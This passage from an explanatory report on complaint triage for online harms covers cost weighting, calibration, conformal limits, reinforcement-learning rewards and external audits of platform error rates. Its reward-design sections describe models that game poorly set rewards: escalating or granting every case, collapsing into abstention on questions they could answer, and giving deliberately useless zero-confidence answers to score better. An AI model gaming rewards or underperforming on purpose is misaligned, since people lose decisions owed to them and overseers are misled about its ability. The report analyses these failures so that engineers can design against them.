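To build in a cost ratio of 10:1, engineers can multiply the loss on valid complaints by ten. Consider a group of complaints that the model can't tell apart, with a share p of them valid. The average weighted loss is:

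−[10p × ln(s) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)]

This is lowest when 10p ÷ s equals (1 − p) ÷ (1 − s), which gives:

s = 10p ÷ (10p + 1 − p)

Without the weight, the best score is p. The weight multiplies the odds by ten. The table shows the effect on the six scores in the earlier queue of 10,000 complaints.

| True probability | Score after tenfold weighting | Decision at a threshold of 0.50 | Decision at a threshold of 0.09 |
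|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.17 | Deny | Grant |
| 0.04 | 0.29 | Deny | Grant |
| 0.15 | 0.64 | Grant | Grant |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | Grant | Grant |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | Grant | Grant |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | Grant | Grant |

The weighted model with a threshold of 0.50 makes the same decisions as an unweighted model with the cost-based threshold of 0.09. If the platform also lowers the weighted model's threshold to 0.09, it counts the cost twice. A weighted score of 0.09 corresponds to a true probability of just under 1%, so the platform acts as if a false denial were 100 times as bad as a false approval. In this queue it would grant everything, at a total cost of 7,000 instead of 4,100. This mistake is easy to make when one team trains the model and another sets the threshold.

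Engineers can cause the same shift without meaning to. If valid complaints are scarce, they may add copies of them to the training data, and ten copies of each have the same effect as a weight of ten. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that rebalancing the data this way distorted the probabilities of decision-tree models. A common accuracy score stayed flat or rose slightly, so anyone who used it to choose a model would have missed the problem. One recalibration step on held-out data corrected most of the distortion.

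Reversing the formula is a less reliable repair, because a real model may not have learned exactly the shift that the formula predicts. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, tested this on software that ranks bank products for each customer, with a separately weighted score for each product. The weights cut the quality of the ranking from 0.808 to 0.117, and the predicted shift explained only 23% of the loss. Recalibrating each product's scores against real outcomes restored the quality to 0.784. The weights ran from 78 into the millions, so a weight of ten should do less damage. But a platform could have the same problem if it trained one classifier for each harm, with different weights, and then ranked all complaints in a single queue. Complaints about the most heavily weighted harm would rank above others that were more likely to be valid.

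Unweighted probabilities are also easier to reuse. A platform can apply a low threshold to a score when deciding whether to hide a post and a high threshold to the same score when deciding whether to ban an account. If it revises a cost ratio, it only has to change the threshold. A weighted model fits one cost ratio, so it needs retraining or correction for any action with a different ratio.

### Whether cost weights produce a better model

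Weighting could still be worthwhile if it made the model more accurate on the cases where errors do the most harm. A small model can't be accurate everywhere, and weights might direct its limited capacity to those cases. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) tested a version of this idea in which every item has its own cost.

They derive the cost of misjudging a comment from how people voted on it. If ten people rate a comment and all call it toxic, a model that disagrees has made a clear mistake. If they split six to four, either answer is defensible. The cost is the absolute value of ln[(toxic votes + 1) ÷ (non-toxic votes + 1)], which is 2.40 for the unanimous comment and 0.34 for the divided one. Their measure, normalized excess cost, is the total cost of the items the model misjudged divided by the cost of misjudging every item. If every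 item has the same cost, it equals the ordinary error rate.

On 1.8 million public comments, a simple model misjudged 5.3% of its test items but had a normalized excess cost of only 1.8%. The average mistake therefore carried about a third of the average comment's cost, so the model's mistakes were mostly on comments that had divided the raters. For photographs of wild and cultivated plants, the two measures were much closer, with an error rate of 11.7% and a normalized excess cost of 10.4%.

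The measure has a serious limitation for complaints, because agreement among raters isn't the same as harm. In the OpenWeb survey described earlier, most users voted to keep up a comment that exposed private information. Toxic comments also tended to divide raters more than harmless ones did, so the measure gives missed violations little weight. Kang and Mussmann allow for other sources of cost, and a platform could multiply the cost of wrongly denying a valid complaint by ten. Denying one that split the raters six to four would then cost 3.4, more than the 2.4 for granting a complaint that all ten raters called invalid.

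Training with the item costs as weights reduced normalized excess cost from 4.2% to 3.6% on photographs of injured turkeys, raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% on the plants and made almost no difference on the comments. When Kang and Mussmann retrained the whole image network instead of only its last layer, weighting helped on the plants too. They suggest that weights help when a model can predict from the input how costly an item is. One method, focal loss, did very badly at its stronger settings, with a normalized excess cost above 80% on all four real datasets. It gives less weight to items the model is already confident about, and those were the clear-cut, high-cost ones.

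These experiments weighted items by how clear they were, so they don't directly test a tenfold weight on every valid complaint. But they give a platform little reason to expect cost weights to improve a model's judgement, especially on text. Training for accurate probabilities is the better default, and engineers can test weights against it and use them only if they perform better.

### Capping one error instead of pricing both

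People who can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree that a platform should wrongly deny no more than 5% of valid complaints about intimate images. Neyman–Pearson classification starts with such a limit and, within it, makes the other error, upholding invalid complaints, as rare as possible. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that cost-based training gives no such limit.

To apply the 5% limit, the platform keeps some valid complaints out of training, say 200, and scores them with the finished model. A threshold that leaves ten of them, or 5%, below it would be too high, because the 200 are only a sample and the true miss rate would exceed 5% about 58% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) proposes a stricter threshold that allows for chance. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit, the platform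 would set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, which leaves four of the 200 below it. Reaching that confidence requires at least 59 held-out valid complaints for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

Conformal methods are based on similar reasoning. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of legitimate emails that a phishing and spam filter flags. For each new email, the software counts how many of 2,000 known legitimate emails scored at least as high, adds one and divides by 2,001. With a limit of 1%, it flags the email only if the result is 0.01 or less, which means at most 19 of the legitimate emails scored that high.

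The limit held in the tests, but the method caught fewer bad emails. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, gave only 11 different scores. An ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails, and temperature scaling changed nothing because it can't separate tied scores. The conformal method flagged only 0.8% of legitimate emails, but the share of bad emails it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, also an older model, that share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three runs gave finer scores and raised it to 73.2%. If a platform used such a limit to protect posters, it could miss many more valid complaints from victims than it had planned for.

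Conformal risk control extends the method to errors of different sizes. Suppose a false denial counts as 1 for an intimate image and 0.1 for an insult, and the platform wants an average loss of at most 0.02 per complaint. Under the rule in *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, the platform adds up the losses on its held-out complaints, adds one, and divides by the number of complaints plus one. The result must be no more than 0.02, so with 999 complaints the platform can use the highest threshold at which the losses total no more than 19. This works because lowering the threshold can only reduce false denials. It doesn't work if the total also includes false approvals, which rise as the threshold falls. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the standard method can then fail arbitrarily badly and offers an extension for such cases.

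A cap on an error rate also implies a cost ratio, even if nobody states it. In the queue of 10,000 complaints, a 5% limit on false denials allows a threshold of 0.09, which denies 100 of the 3,000 valid complaints and wrongly grants 3,100 invalid ones. A 1% limit on false approvals allows only 70 invalid complaints to be granted. Granting only the complaints that scored 0.90 would already wrongly grant 150, so the platform would have to deny everything. Each limit sounds reasonable by itself, but no threshold satisfies both, although a better model might make that possible.

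All these guarantees assume that new complaints resemble the held-out ones, so they can fail when a new kind of scam appears. They also depend on accurate labels. If reviewers have marked some invalid complaints as valid, the threshold has to fall to accommodate those complaints' low scores. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that label errors can make the method much stricter than intended, and proposes a correction. A limit that holds for all complaints together may also fail for those in one language. Bista and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee fairness between groups.

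Some evidence supports building a limit on one type of error into training. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) set a limit on misses for a model that marks tumours in medical images. Training with the limit reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average compared with methods that applied it only after training. Nobody appears to have repeated this with complaints about online harm.

### Giving a language model the rules and the costs

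A language model can read a platform's rules each time it judges a complaint, so the platform can change its rules without retraining the model. But the model has to find the relevant clause in a long document. *LPG* (2026) found that some alternatives were more than ten times faster than models that reason step by step. *AdaGuard* (2026) reduces the delay by having the model reason only about the policies it predicts will be hard to apply.

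More detailed rules can change the balance of errors. In the Bluesky tests described earlier, Majumdar and colleagues gave models either short definitions of each violation or those definitions plus their detailed scope and exceptions. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the details roughly halved the number flagged. A platform that shortens its prompt to save money may therefore get more false approvals even if it leaves the threshold unchanged. Specialised training was no substitute for detailed rules, since a version of Llama built for safety checks did much worse on random posts than the general model it was based on, even when given the full policy.

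The platform could also put the error costs in the prompt and let the model choose the action. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small open models this way on cases from medicine, finance and other fields. They first asked for a probability, then added the costs of the two errors in a fresh prompt, at ratios from 10:1 to 1:10, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

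When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Adding the error costs to the prompt also shifted the stated probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation, although the evidence hadn't changed. If a prompt left out one or both costs, the models seldom detected the omission. Step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions in the three strongest models. Fine-tuning, which means further training on worked examples, cut the contradictions in those models to below 2%, but only on questions worded like the examples.

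The largest of these models had 12 billion parameters, and Yamin and colleagues note that leading models are fairly coherent. Still, a platform can avoid the problem by asking the model only for a probability, without mentioning costs, and having ordinary code compare that probability with the threshold.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at Meta

A prompt may not be enough for a complicated policy, and expert labels for training are expensive. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that expert reviewers at Meta take a couple of months to train and then produce only a few hundred labels a week. The researchers compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers, a rule scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. On three moderation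 tasks, reinforcement learning with a few hundred examples often matched or beat fine-tuning with tens of thousands.

Rewarding the model only for correct verdicts shortened its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and taught it to go straight to a label. Adding rewards for the length and quality of the reasoning improved both its decisions and its explanations. The scores also clustered near 0 and 1, as in the reasoning model that Na examined, because the model had usually reached an answer in its reasoning before it gave its verdict.

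The researchers tried two remedies. When they averaged the score over several separate chains of reasoning, the model found three to five more of every 100 violations, with the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct. On another task, they had the model give a first verdict, answer specific questions about the evidence and then decide again. With 90% of flags again correct, the share of violations it found rose from 5% to 59%. A platform that trains a model this way should therefore check the spread of the model's scores as well as its verdicts.

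### A reward table for grant, deny and escalate

Reinforcement learning can include the costs directly as penalties. Suppose again that a false denial costs 10, a false approval 1 and a review 0.5, and that reviewers are always right. The first row of the table shows rewards that match those costs, and each of the other rows contains a mistake. The last column shows the total true cost of using each resulting policy on the queue of 10,000 complaints.

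| Reward design | Correct decision | False approval | False denial | Escalation | Policy that earns the most | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the costs | 0 | −1 | −10 | −0.5 | Deny below 0.05, grant above 0.50, escalate the rest | 3,250 |
| Bonus for correct decisions | +1 | −1 | −10 | −0.5 | Deny below 0.14, grant above 0.25, escalate the rest | 3,400 |
| Free escalation | 0 | −1 | −10 | 0 | Escalate everything | 5,000 |
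| Free false approvals | 0 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | Grant everything | 7,000 |
| Equal penalties | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Grant above 0.50, deny the rest, never escalate | 10,500 |

If escalation carries no penalty, the model can avoid all penalties by passing every case to a person, so training gives it no incentive to decide any. If false approvals carry no penalty, it can do the same by granting every case. A one-point bonus for correct decisions changes the ratio between the two errors from 10:1 to 5.5:1, because a false denial then scores 11 points less than a correct decision and a false approval 2 points less.

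The equal-penalty design is common in research on models that may decline to answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this design makes declining worthwhile only when the model is less than 50% confident. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a triage model trained this way would never gain by escalating.

A correct reward table can still fail because of how training uses the rewards. GRPO, a popular method that Meta's researchers used in the study above, compares several attempts at the same case. Suppose the model grants a valid complaint three times and denies it once, for rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −10. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +0.58 for each grant and −1.73 for the denial. A penalty of −1 would give the same results. When every attempt is a grant or a denial, the model therefore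 learns as if both errors were equally bad. Engineers can keep the cost ratio by subtracting the average without dividing.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove a related result for models that may abstain and describe a worse failure. They rewarded a model for correct answers, penalised wrong ones and gave nothing for abstaining. Most questions were hard enough that answering lost points on average, so training made the model less likely to answer any question, including those it could answer correctly. Once it almost never answered, it had almost no chance to learn that answering easy questions earned points. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, weakened at the same time.

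During the collapse, a small model's median probability of trying 500 questions it could answer fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps. Engineers could mistake such a collapse for progress because the average reward rises when the model stops losing points. A triage model could similarly come to escalate everything, so engineers should track the share of cases it escalates throughout training.

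Adjusting the reward for escalation may not give fine control either. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as a setting that controls how often a model abstains. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) trained separate models with different values of this reward and found that behavior changed abruptly. At −1, the same reward as for a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 they answered far less, and raising the reward further had little consistent effect.

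### Rewarding honest confidence

Che and colleagues recommend having the model always give an answer and a confidence level during training, and applying the threshold only when the system is in use. This applies the first of the two strategies to reinforcement learning, and it needs a reward for honest confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared gap between that result and the model's stated confidence. A correct answer given with 80% confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one at the same confidence scores −0.64.

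On questions that require combining several texts, training with this combined reward gave a calibration error of 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for a reward for correct answers alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63% respectively. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, training for correct answers alone made calibration worse than in the original model, while the combined reward roughly halved the original model's error, to 21 points. A platform would still have to recalibrate the scores.

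*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can earn more by failing deliberately if the confidence penalty is too large relative to the reward for a correct answer. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right. An honest answer with 50% confidence earns 0.25 on average at the original penalty, but −0.25 if the penalty is tripled. A deliberately useless answer with zero confidence earns 0 in both cases. Triage can avoid this risk by having the model report only the probability that a complaint is valid, which leaves no separate answer to sabotage.

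*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging the rewards for every possible threshold, from 0 to 1, produces essentially the same formula as the squared penalty. Each threshold corresponds to a cost ratio, so training with the squared penalty in effect prepares a model for all cost ratios at once. This suits a platform that needs a different ratio for each harm and action.

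Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary if the platform knows the right answers. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that ordinary training on known labels reaches the same optimum with less random variation. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the platform sees only the result of the action it took, or wants to improve the model's reasoning.

### Labels that are missing or biased

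Every method so far requires data on which complaints were valid, and platforms mostly get this from complaints that people reviewed. With the cut-offs in the first row of the reward table, software denies 4,000 of the 10,000 complaints unread, and 100 of those 4,000 are valid. Suppose ten of the 100 reporters appeal and win. If the platform treats every other denial as correct, it will record 0.25% of the denied complaints as valid, when the true share is 2.5%. The illustrative threshold for hiding an intimate image, about 0.012 (1.2%), lies between these two figures, so the next model would deny complaints that it should grant. It would also produce more unread denials, which would be used to train the model after it.

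A platform's own records can omit many violations. Majumdar and colleagues checked Bluesky posts that resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had not labelled, and found that about 35% broke the rules. A model trained on Bluesky's labels would have learned to leave all of these posts alone.

Appeals correct only some wrongly rejected complaints, and some people are much more likely to appeal than others. Those who do tend to have time, confidence in the platform's language and perhaps an organisation behind them, so a model trained on their cases learns what persistent people complain about. If a teenager gives up after one rejection, the complaint stays in the training data labelled as invalid, even if it was valid.

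Reviewers also disagree, and the usual solution, a majority vote, brings back the equal-cost threshold. If three of ten reviewers consider a complaint valid, a majority vote records it as invalid and trains the model to score it near 0. Recording the share of votes trains the model to score it 0.3, well above a threshold of 0.09. Kang and Mussmann cite research in which keeping the full spread of votes worked better than more complex methods. They also warn that apparent ambiguity can reflect bias, for example when few of the raters belong to the group a comment targets. They advise platforms to recruit varied raters, report who they were and check whether disagreement is concentrated in particular groups. A language model's stated confidence would be a poor substitute for the votes, since on the public comments it had almost no relation to how much people agreed.

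### Random review of automatic denials

A platform can get the missing labels by having people review a random sample of automatic denials, whether or not anyone appeals. Suppose it checks 200 of the 4,000 denials and finds five valid complaints. It can then estimate that about 100 of all the denials were wrong, although chance alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 33 to 230. At 0.5 units per review, the sample costs 100 units, and correcting the five false denials recovers up to 50. The remaining cost of at least 50 units is for information the platform can't get from appeals.

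Reviewers' mistakes can greatly inflate the estimate because valid complaints are rare among the denials. Reviewers with a 10% error rate would mark about 24 of the 200 as valid, and 19 or 20 of those would be wrong. The platform would conclude that 12% of its denials were mistakes, nearly five times the true figure. A second, independent review of every complaint the first reviewer called valid would reduce the expected number marked valid to about six.

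If the platform reviews a random one in 20 denied complaints, engineers should count each reviewed case 20 times in the training data, since it stands for 20 denials. This weight moves the model's scores towards the true probabilities, unlike a weight based on the cost of an error, which moves them away. The platform can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where valid complaints are more common, as long as every denial has some chance of selection and its weight reflects that chance. It should also sample automatic approvals, because many posters never appeal.

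### A test plan before launch

A model that has passed through all these steps still needs a test on complaints it hasn't seen. A reasonable plan has five steps:

1. Before anyone sees results, write down the cost ratio for each harm and action, the highest acceptable miss rate and false-alarm rate, and who can stop the launch.
2. Build the test set from random samples of all complaints, including those that software granted or denied unread. Use complaints from after the training period, and have two reviewers judge each one without seeing the software's answer.
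3. Run the whole system, including its threshold, escalations and reviewers, alongside the current one without letting it act.
4. Report the cost-weighted error, the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of cases escalated. Compare them with the current system and with granting everything, then recalculate the costs at half and double the chosen ratio.
5. Report the same figures for each harm, language and affected group.

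The table shows why the last step matters. It describes a hypothetical system that decides every complaint itself, where 30% of complaints in each language are valid and a false denial is ten times as bad as a false approval.

| | Complaints | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions | Cost per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,000 | 3% | 40% | 71% | 37 |
| Second language | 2,000 | 15% | 30% | 75% | 66 |
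| Together | 10,000 | 5.4% | 38% | 72% | 43 |

If the platform allowed a miss rate of up to 6%, the system would pass overall. The system makes a higher share of correct decisions in the second language, even though its error cost there is nearly twice as high. The platform should first check the calibration for that language.

Results broken down by group have to cover both the people targeted in posts and the posters who attract hostile reports. Platforms often don't know who belongs to which group, and guessing would create a new privacy risk. Testers can instead write pairs of complaints that differ only in the identity of the person involved, or ask volunteers to contribute real cases.

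If a system handles 20 valid complaints in some language without missing any, its true miss rate in that language could still be as high as 14%. People should keep deciding complaints in that language until the platform has tested the system on more of them.

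## Auditing a platform's errors from outside

Outsiders have to take a platform's tests of its own system on trust, even when the tests are careful. An outside audit would measure how often the platform rejects valid complaints and how often it upholds invalid ones. No one appears to have published a full audit like this for a large platform. The available evidence comes from test reports, leaked documents, company statistics and regulators' inquiries, and most of it covers only one of the two errors.

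### Sampling denied and granted complaints

The ideal audit starts with a list of every complaint the platform closed in some period, including those that expired or that nobody opened. The auditor, rather than the platform, draws random samples of denials and grants from the list and shuffles them together so that the independent experts who review them can't tell what the platform decided. The experts then judge each complaint again, using a copy of the content saved when the complaint arrived.

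Suppose a platform denied 100,000 complaints and granted 30,000. The experts judge 400 of the denials and find 60 wrong, which is 15%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. They also judge 400 of the grants and find 40 wrong, or 10%. Applying those rates to all the decisions gives these estimates:

| | Valid complaints | Invalid complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 15,000 | 85,000 | 100,000 |
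| Granted | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 42,000 | 88,000 | 130,000 |

The platform denied about 15,000 of 42,000 valid complaints, a miss rate of about 36%. The true rate is probably between 30% and 41%, allowing for chance in the sample of denials. The false-alarm rate is 3,000 out of 88,000, or about 3%.

The platform could describe the same 15,000 false denials in several accurate ways. They are 15% of its denials, 36% of valid complaints and 12% of all complaints. If users published ten billion posts in the same period, the number of false denials equals 0.00015% of the number of posts. Only the 36% figure measures how likely the platform is to deny a valid complaint. The platform could also truthfully announce that it decided 86% of complaints correctly.

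The auditor needs both samples to calculate a miss rate. If the platform had granted only 1,000 valid complaints instead of 27,000, the same 15,000 false denials would mean a miss rate of 94%.

A sample of 400 denials is too small to show how the platform handles a rare harm. If 2% of denials concern intimate images, the sample will contain about eight such denials. If three of those eight were wrong, the true error rate for denials of this kind could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Auditors therefore need separate samples for grave harms and smaller languages.

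The experts' own mistakes also affect the estimate. If they misjudge 5% of valid complaints and 5% of invalid ones, the same sample results would imply a miss rate of about 28% instead of 36%. Having two experts judge each case separately, and a third settle disagreements, would reduce these mistakes.

### Test reports about intimate images

Outsiders who can't see a platform's files can test its decisions by submitting complaints whose correct outcome they already know. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, did this in the X experiment mentioned earlier, before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. They generated nude images of five fictional women and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts in total.

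The researchers then posed as the women and reported the posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity and those from the other five as copyright infringement. X granted every copyright report within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted the images. Three weeks later it had acted on none of the nudity reports.

Each route received 25 reports, but X may not have made 25 separate decisions on each. In the copyright group, X removed all the images of a given woman within minutes of each other, so it probably handled them as a batch. If the 25 nudity reports were independent, the result would suggest that X removed fewer than about 11% of such images. If X handled them as five batches, the true removal rate could have been as high as 45%. Either way, X would have failed most of the people who reported.

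The posts also averaged only about eight views after three weeks, so a queue that ranks content by how quickly it spreads would have put them near the bottom. The result may not reflect how X treated images that were spreading widely, although even one view can badly hurt a victim if the viewer knows her.

X also granted all the copyright claims, and these were probably false approvals. The women who supposedly owned the images didn't exist, their addresses were random, and US copyright law generally doesn't protect images that a machine made without human authorship. X could hardly have known this from the notices. But when the researchers sent a shorter copyright notice in a trial run, X asked for more information, so it apparently checked whether a notice was complete but not whether it was true.

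The experiment can't show how many lawful posts a platform would remove under legal pressure. When the removal duty took effect in May 2026, Li warned that mandatory fast removal "risks creating collateral damage," Hindi reports.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment since then. The closest check is Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, which examined reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline, all but Apple's App Store had some way to report synthetic intimate images. On Bluesky, a victim had to log in and choose "Adult content" before the right option appeared. The check measures the share of platforms that offer a way to report, so a platform that offered a clear form and then rejected every complaint would pass.

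In an October 2026 audit, *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in such material or otherwise associated them with it. Manipulated sexual images of eight members were online at the time. Pages about another 22 showed their portrait or biography next to a link to a "nudify" tool.

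The researchers filed no complaints, so these figures describe exposure rather than errors in triage. But they do show exposure that an audit of complaints would miss, because many of the sites are small and based outside the EU, and victims can't complain about images they don't know exist. Removing an image from a site may not be enough. Google still listed results for 26 members from sites that authorities had already seized, in some cases nearly four months earlier.

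### Test reports about hate speech

In a larger test in the EU from 3 November to 12 December 2025, organisations with expertise in hate speech sent notices to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and recorded how the platforms responded. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 notices. The platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content and reviewed 57.7% of the notices within 24 hours.

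Together, the platforms met their promise to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours. But the share reviewed within 24 hours measures only speed, so a platform that wrongly rejected every notice within an hour would score 100%.

The remaining 39.4% of content is not a reliable measure of false denials. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that every platform in the test except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors. Many of the errors seem to have arisen because the organisations used the wrong reporting channel.

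Leaving out such cases can change the result a lot. TikTok received 362 notices, of which the exercise counted 241 as valid cases. It removed 83.8% of the content that organisations reported through special channels and 67.7% of the content they reported through the ordinary one. If TikTok left up all the content in the other 121 notices, its removal rate for the full 362 would be between 45% and 56%. Excluding notices sent through the wrong channel makes sense for measuring how well that channel works, but less sense for measuring whether victims get help, since many ordinary users also choose the wrong form.

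The test's removal rates also differ from those reported by one of its participants. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) lists digiQ, the Slovak organisation whose tests appeared earlier, among the participants. In digiQ's annual report, TikTok left up nearly 80% of the content reported through the ordinary route, whereas in the EU-wide test it left up about 32%. The two figures cover different countries and posts, and probably rest on different rules for excluding cases, so neither can be used as TikTok's miss rate across the EU.

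The exercise also tested only one kind of error. The organisations reported posts they believed were illegal, so a platform that removed every reported post would have had a perfect removal rate. A better test would mix in lawful posts that resemble hate speech, such as a news report that quotes a slur. The testers should publish those posts themselves, because a false complaint about a stranger's post could get that person punished.

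### Rejected scam reports in Meta's documents

Leaked documents sometimes contain a platform's miss rate, the figure that outsiders most need and companies rarely publish. The 2025 Reuters investigation reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes includes the 2023 estimate, mentioned earlier, that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports users filed each week about fraudsters who messaged them. Reducing that rate to 75%, as staff hoped, would have raised the number of valid reports Meta acted on from about 4,000 a week to 25,000, but 75,000 a week would still have failed.

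The estimate covers messages on Facebook and Instagram in 2023, not scam advertisements or other harms. It combines reports that Meta ignored with reports it wrongly rejected, although fixing the first problem may need more reviewers and fixing the second may need better judgement. It leaves out invalid reports, so it can't show how often Meta wrongly approved one. Reuters also doesn't explain how staff decided which reports were valid.

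Meta's rules didn't cover many obvious scams. Police in Singapore gave Meta a list of 146 scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23%, or about 34, broke its rules. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter," according to a company presentation. An auditor who applied Meta's rules would count a rejected complaint about those tickets as correct, while one who applied the law on fraud would probably count it as a false denial. An audit should therefore report results under both standards.

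The number of errors an audit finds also depends on whether it counts reports or accounts. In another case in the investigation, hackers took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports from her and her friends before it took the account down. By then a former colleague had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had also lost money. By her estimate, Meta made more than 100 false denials if each report counts separately, but only one if the audit counts accounts. A good audit would publish both figures, because the report count reflects how people experience the reporting system and the account count reflects how many dangerous accounts stay up.

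In its defence, Meta said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58%, but this doesn't show how it handles those reports. Reports could fall because there are fewer scams or because people no longer expect Meta to act. The 58% also concerns advertisements, while the 96% concerns messages. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* adds that no platform publicly reports how common scams are on its service, which makes it difficult to compare Meta with its competitors.

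### What transparency reports count

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. Since July 2025 platforms have had to collect their data in a common format, and the first reports in that format came out in early 2026.

A common format makes it easier to compare numbers, but the Act doesn't prescribe how a platform should identify mistakes. One easy method is to count the automated removals that the platform later reversed. Suppose software removes a million posts, 80,000 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the affected posters appeals and wins. The platform would report an error rate of 0.8%, although the true rate is 8%. It could lower the published rate further by making appeals harder.

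Having staff recheck a random sample of removals would avoid that problem but would still miss false denials, because a denied complaint leads to no removal. The EU's public database of moderation decisions has the same gap. Platforms must submit their reasons for restricting content or accounts, but not for rejecting a complaint, so researchers can search the database's millions of records only for false approvals.

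Readers can't work out either error rate from counts of complaints alone. For example, Automattic lists by type the 120 notices of illegal content it received in the second half of 2025, including 38 about hate speech and 26 about terrorism. Readers would also need the outcome of each notice and an independent judgement of whether it was valid.

The Act also requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) finds that results are steadily improving, but that content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult. These audits check whether a platform meets its legal duties, so a platform could meet its duty to notify people of decisions on their complaints even if many of those decisions were wrong.

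In its integrity report for the first half of 2026, Meta said that users worldwide produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million pieces in three months.

The denominator includes all the content that Meta never considered removing, so the percentage would look small even if many removals were mistakes. If Meta removed one billion of 200 billion items and 100 million of those removals were wrong, it could report an error rate of 0.05%, although one removal in ten was a mistake. The figure also leaves out harmful content that stayed up, so a platform that removed nothing would have an error rate of 0%.

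The same report mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. A quarterly average can hide a short failure, so daily error figures for major failures would help outsiders see them.

### Meta's claim that AI makes fewer mistakes

The claim mentioned earlier, which Dupré quotes in full, is that Meta's newer AI systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. "Mistakes" most naturally means wrongful enforcement, or false approvals, and the 10% concerns false denials. The claim therefore covers both errors, which is an improvement on the 0.1% figure. But both percentages are relative to human performance, which Meta didn't state.

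The missing baseline makes a large difference to victims. The table shows what finding 10% more violations would mean for three hypothetical groups of reviewers.

| Violations people find | Violations AI finds | Miss rate with people | Miss rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10% | 1% |
| 60% | 66% | 40% | 34% |
| 20% | 22% | 80% | 78% |

Meta's statement is consistent with every row of the table, from the first, where AI almost eliminates missed violations, to the last, where nearly four in five victims still get no help.

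It's also unclear who decided which answers were right. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers. If people with the same training as those reviewers also judged the test, they might approve errors the models had learned from their colleagues. The results would be more convincing if people outside the company judged the answers.

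Meta reported much more impressive results earlier, in March 2026. It said its AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with more than 60% fewer mistakes, and had stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta did not publish the number of cases in the first test or the total number of scam attempts in the second. The later average of 13% suggests that sexual solicitation was an unusually favourable category, though the tests may not have been comparable.

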